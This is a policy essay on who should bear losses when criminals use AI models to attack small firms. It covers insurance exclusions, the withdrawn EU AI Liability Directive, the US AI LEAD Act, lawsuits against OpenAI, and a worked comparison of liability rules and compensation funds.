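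The insurer may refuse a claim if the practice described its security inaccurately when it applied. For example, the application form may ask whether all remote access requires a second proof of identity. If the office manager answers yes, unaware that one old account doesn't require it, the insurer could have grounds to dispute the claim. Such conditions encourage good security, but firms without security staff are the most likely to answer wrongly.

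Some exclusions depend on who the attacker was. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. The requirement targets attacks that seriously disrupt a country, so a single practice's loss would normally stay covered. But individual policies can exclude more, and the ConnectWise attack shows that state-aligned hackers can reach ordinary firms through a supplier.

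Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover, which pays for claims other people make against the policyholder. The clauses matter more to an accounting practice whose AI agent leaks a client's file than to a dentist whose files a criminal has locked. It is unclear how many small firms' cyber policies exclude attacks made with AI. Insurers would find such an exclusion hard to apply, because they can seldom tell from the damage whether the criminal used AI.

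### The law the EU withdrew

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (September 2022) proposed a companion law that would have let companies bring claims. It covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognized. The Commission worried that AI's complexity could make a claim so expensive to prove that victims would give up.

The proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims (EUbusiness, *AI Liability Directive*, 2022). If a victim showed that somebody had broken a relevant obligation and that a link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the damage. Victims could also have asked a court to order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems.

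The dental practice would probably still have lost. It would have had to show that the provider broke an obligation relevant to its loss, and national law would still have decided whether it could claim for lost income. A general-purpose model that a criminal uses for hacking is not normally a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, so the right to disclosure might not have applied. A broader version of the proposal would have been more useful to the practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a study for the Parliament recommended in September 2024 that the proposal include general-purpose AI and become a wider law on software liability.

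The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI rules, but that the proposal was already in difficulty. The Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records that the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

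### American bills and lawsuits

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would go further than either European text. Developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, and strictly liable for defective products that were unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused them in a foreseeable way. Financial injury would count as harm, and contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be void.

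A small company might still be unable to sue under the bill. One heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer," and the bill defines a person to include a corporation. But the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. A dentist who owned a practice personally could sue, but a dentist's company might have to persuade a court that the drafters didn't mean to exclude it.

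The bill could also increase the burden on small firms that use AI. If the developer is insolvent or outside the reach of American courts, the victim could sue the deployer instead. An accounting practice that uses a cheap AI agent from a foreign developer might have to pay damages for the developer's mistakes. The practice could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would face the same obstacles as the victim.

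BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also change AI liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

American courts are hearing claims by people harmed through someone else's use of ChatGPT. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty of them came from people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Plaintiffs in an earlier suit over the same shooting argue that OpenAI was negligent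 because it had flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*).

In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

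A stalking victim's lawsuit may be the case closest to computer crime. She says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. Her complaint stresses that he could not have produced so many such documents so quickly without the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A firm deceived by AI-written invoices could make the same argument.

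Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The decision was procedural and concerned a parallel state case in which the mother's estate is suing OpenAI over her death, as Courthouse News reports. It did not settle what a developer owes to a third party harmed by a user.

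Even if these claimants win, their argument would not automatically work for a dental practice that lost money, because courts protect life and health more readily than income. The Tumbler Ridge claim also depends on what OpenAI knew. Making providers liable only for what they had noticed would give them a reason to monitor less, just as American payment law gives banks little reason to compare names with account numbers. Judging providers by what a reasonable monitoring system would have found avoids that problem.

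### The case for and against making developers pay

The economic argument for developer liability is that unless providers pay for the harm, they have too little financial reason to run checks that could protect thousands of firms. The Commission also said in 2022 that liability gives companies an incentive to follow safety rules. The fairness argument is that a provider earns money from a product it knows some customers will misuse, and it can spread the cost of the harm over all its customers, while an €80,000 loss may close a dental practice.

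But the criminal chose to commit the crime, and on the corrective-justice view the provider may not have wronged the victim at all. We also don't usually make a telephone company pay for fraud committed by telephone. That comparison is weaker when an AI agent breaks into a network itself, because the agent carries out much of the intrusion and the provider trained it to refuse such tasks.

Some developers would also escape liability. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer or representative there, but a criminal can download a Chinese model without going through either. Strict rules that applied only to closed models would push some criminals toward downloadable ones.

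Small developers would find the cost of monitoring harder to bear. A system that costs €1 million a year would take 20% of revenue from a developer earning €5 million, but only 0.01% from one earning €10 billion. The directive gives small software makers some relief by letting a larger manufacturer that builds their code into its product agree not to recover compensation from them, though the small firms remain fully liable to victims.

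The 233 responses to the Commission's consultation split along similar lines. Consumer groups, academics and citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability was disproportionate. Smaller businesses were more willing than large ones to make it easier for victims to prove their claims, perhaps because they expected to be victims as well as defendants.

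### Strict liability, negligence or a fund

Liability could take several forms, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose criminals using one provider's models cost small firms €10 million a year. Basic monitoring costs €1 million and cuts the loss to €4 million. Intensive monitoring costs €4 million and cuts it to €2 million. Basic monitoring is best for society because monitoring and remaining losses together cost €5 million, compared with €6 million under intensive monitoring and €10 million with none.

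Under strict liability, the provider pays for all the harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A safe harbor defines in advance the precautions that are enough to avoid liability, in this case basic monitoring. A compensation fund pays victims out of a levy on the whole industry. The table assumes that victims can always trace an attack to the provider's model.

| Rule | Monitoring the provider would choose | Cost to the provider | Losses left with small firms |
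|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | €0 | €10 million |
| Strict liability | Basic | €5 million | €0 |
| Negligence with a safe harbor | Basic | €1 million | €4 million |
| Fund with a fixed levy | None | Its share of the levy | €0 |

Strict liability looks best for small firms only if we assume that victims can trace the harm. Let *t* be the share of the harm that victims can trace and prove. A strictly liable provider expects to pay 10*t* million euros without monitoring and 1 + 4*t* million with basic monitoring. Monitoring is cheaper for the provider only if 6*t* is greater than 1, so victims must be able to trace and prove more than about 17% of the harm.

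Under negligence, a provider that does basic monitoring avoids all liability, so it compares 10*t* with 1 and monitors if it expects victims to trace more than 10%. Negligence can therefore lead the provider to monitor when strict liability would not. If victims can trace only 5%, neither rule gives the provider enough reason to monitor, and a regulator would have to inspect its monitoring directly.

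A safe harbor has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to write the standard and keep it current, and a list of precautions from early 2025 would have included little about groups of agents that attack on their own. A provider also gains nothing by doing more than the standard requires. But a small developer would know what it had to do, and regulators could require less of developers whose models are too weak to help with an intrusion.

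Of these rules, only the fund would reliably pay the dental practice. The practice would have to prove that it was attacked, but not who attacked it or which model they used. The British rule on bank refunds already works this way for micro-enterprises. The fund could not be limited to AI-assisted attacks without bringing back the problem of tracing, so AI developers would pay for some crimes that did not involve their products. The fund would also be expensive. Paying just £4,000 to each of the roughly 29,000 British micro and small businesses that lose at least that much in a year would cost £116 million.

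A fund could also make firms less careful, which a deductible would address. A fixed levy gives providers no reward for better monitoring. A higher levy on providers that monitor poorly would address this, if independent auditors could test how much misuse each provider misses. The best combination on this evidence is a fund to compensate small firms and a negligence rule, backed by inspections, to make providers monitor. The European Union's directive lets governments set up compensation schemes when nobody liable can pay, but only for the individuals it already protects, so covering an incorporated dental practice would require a new law.
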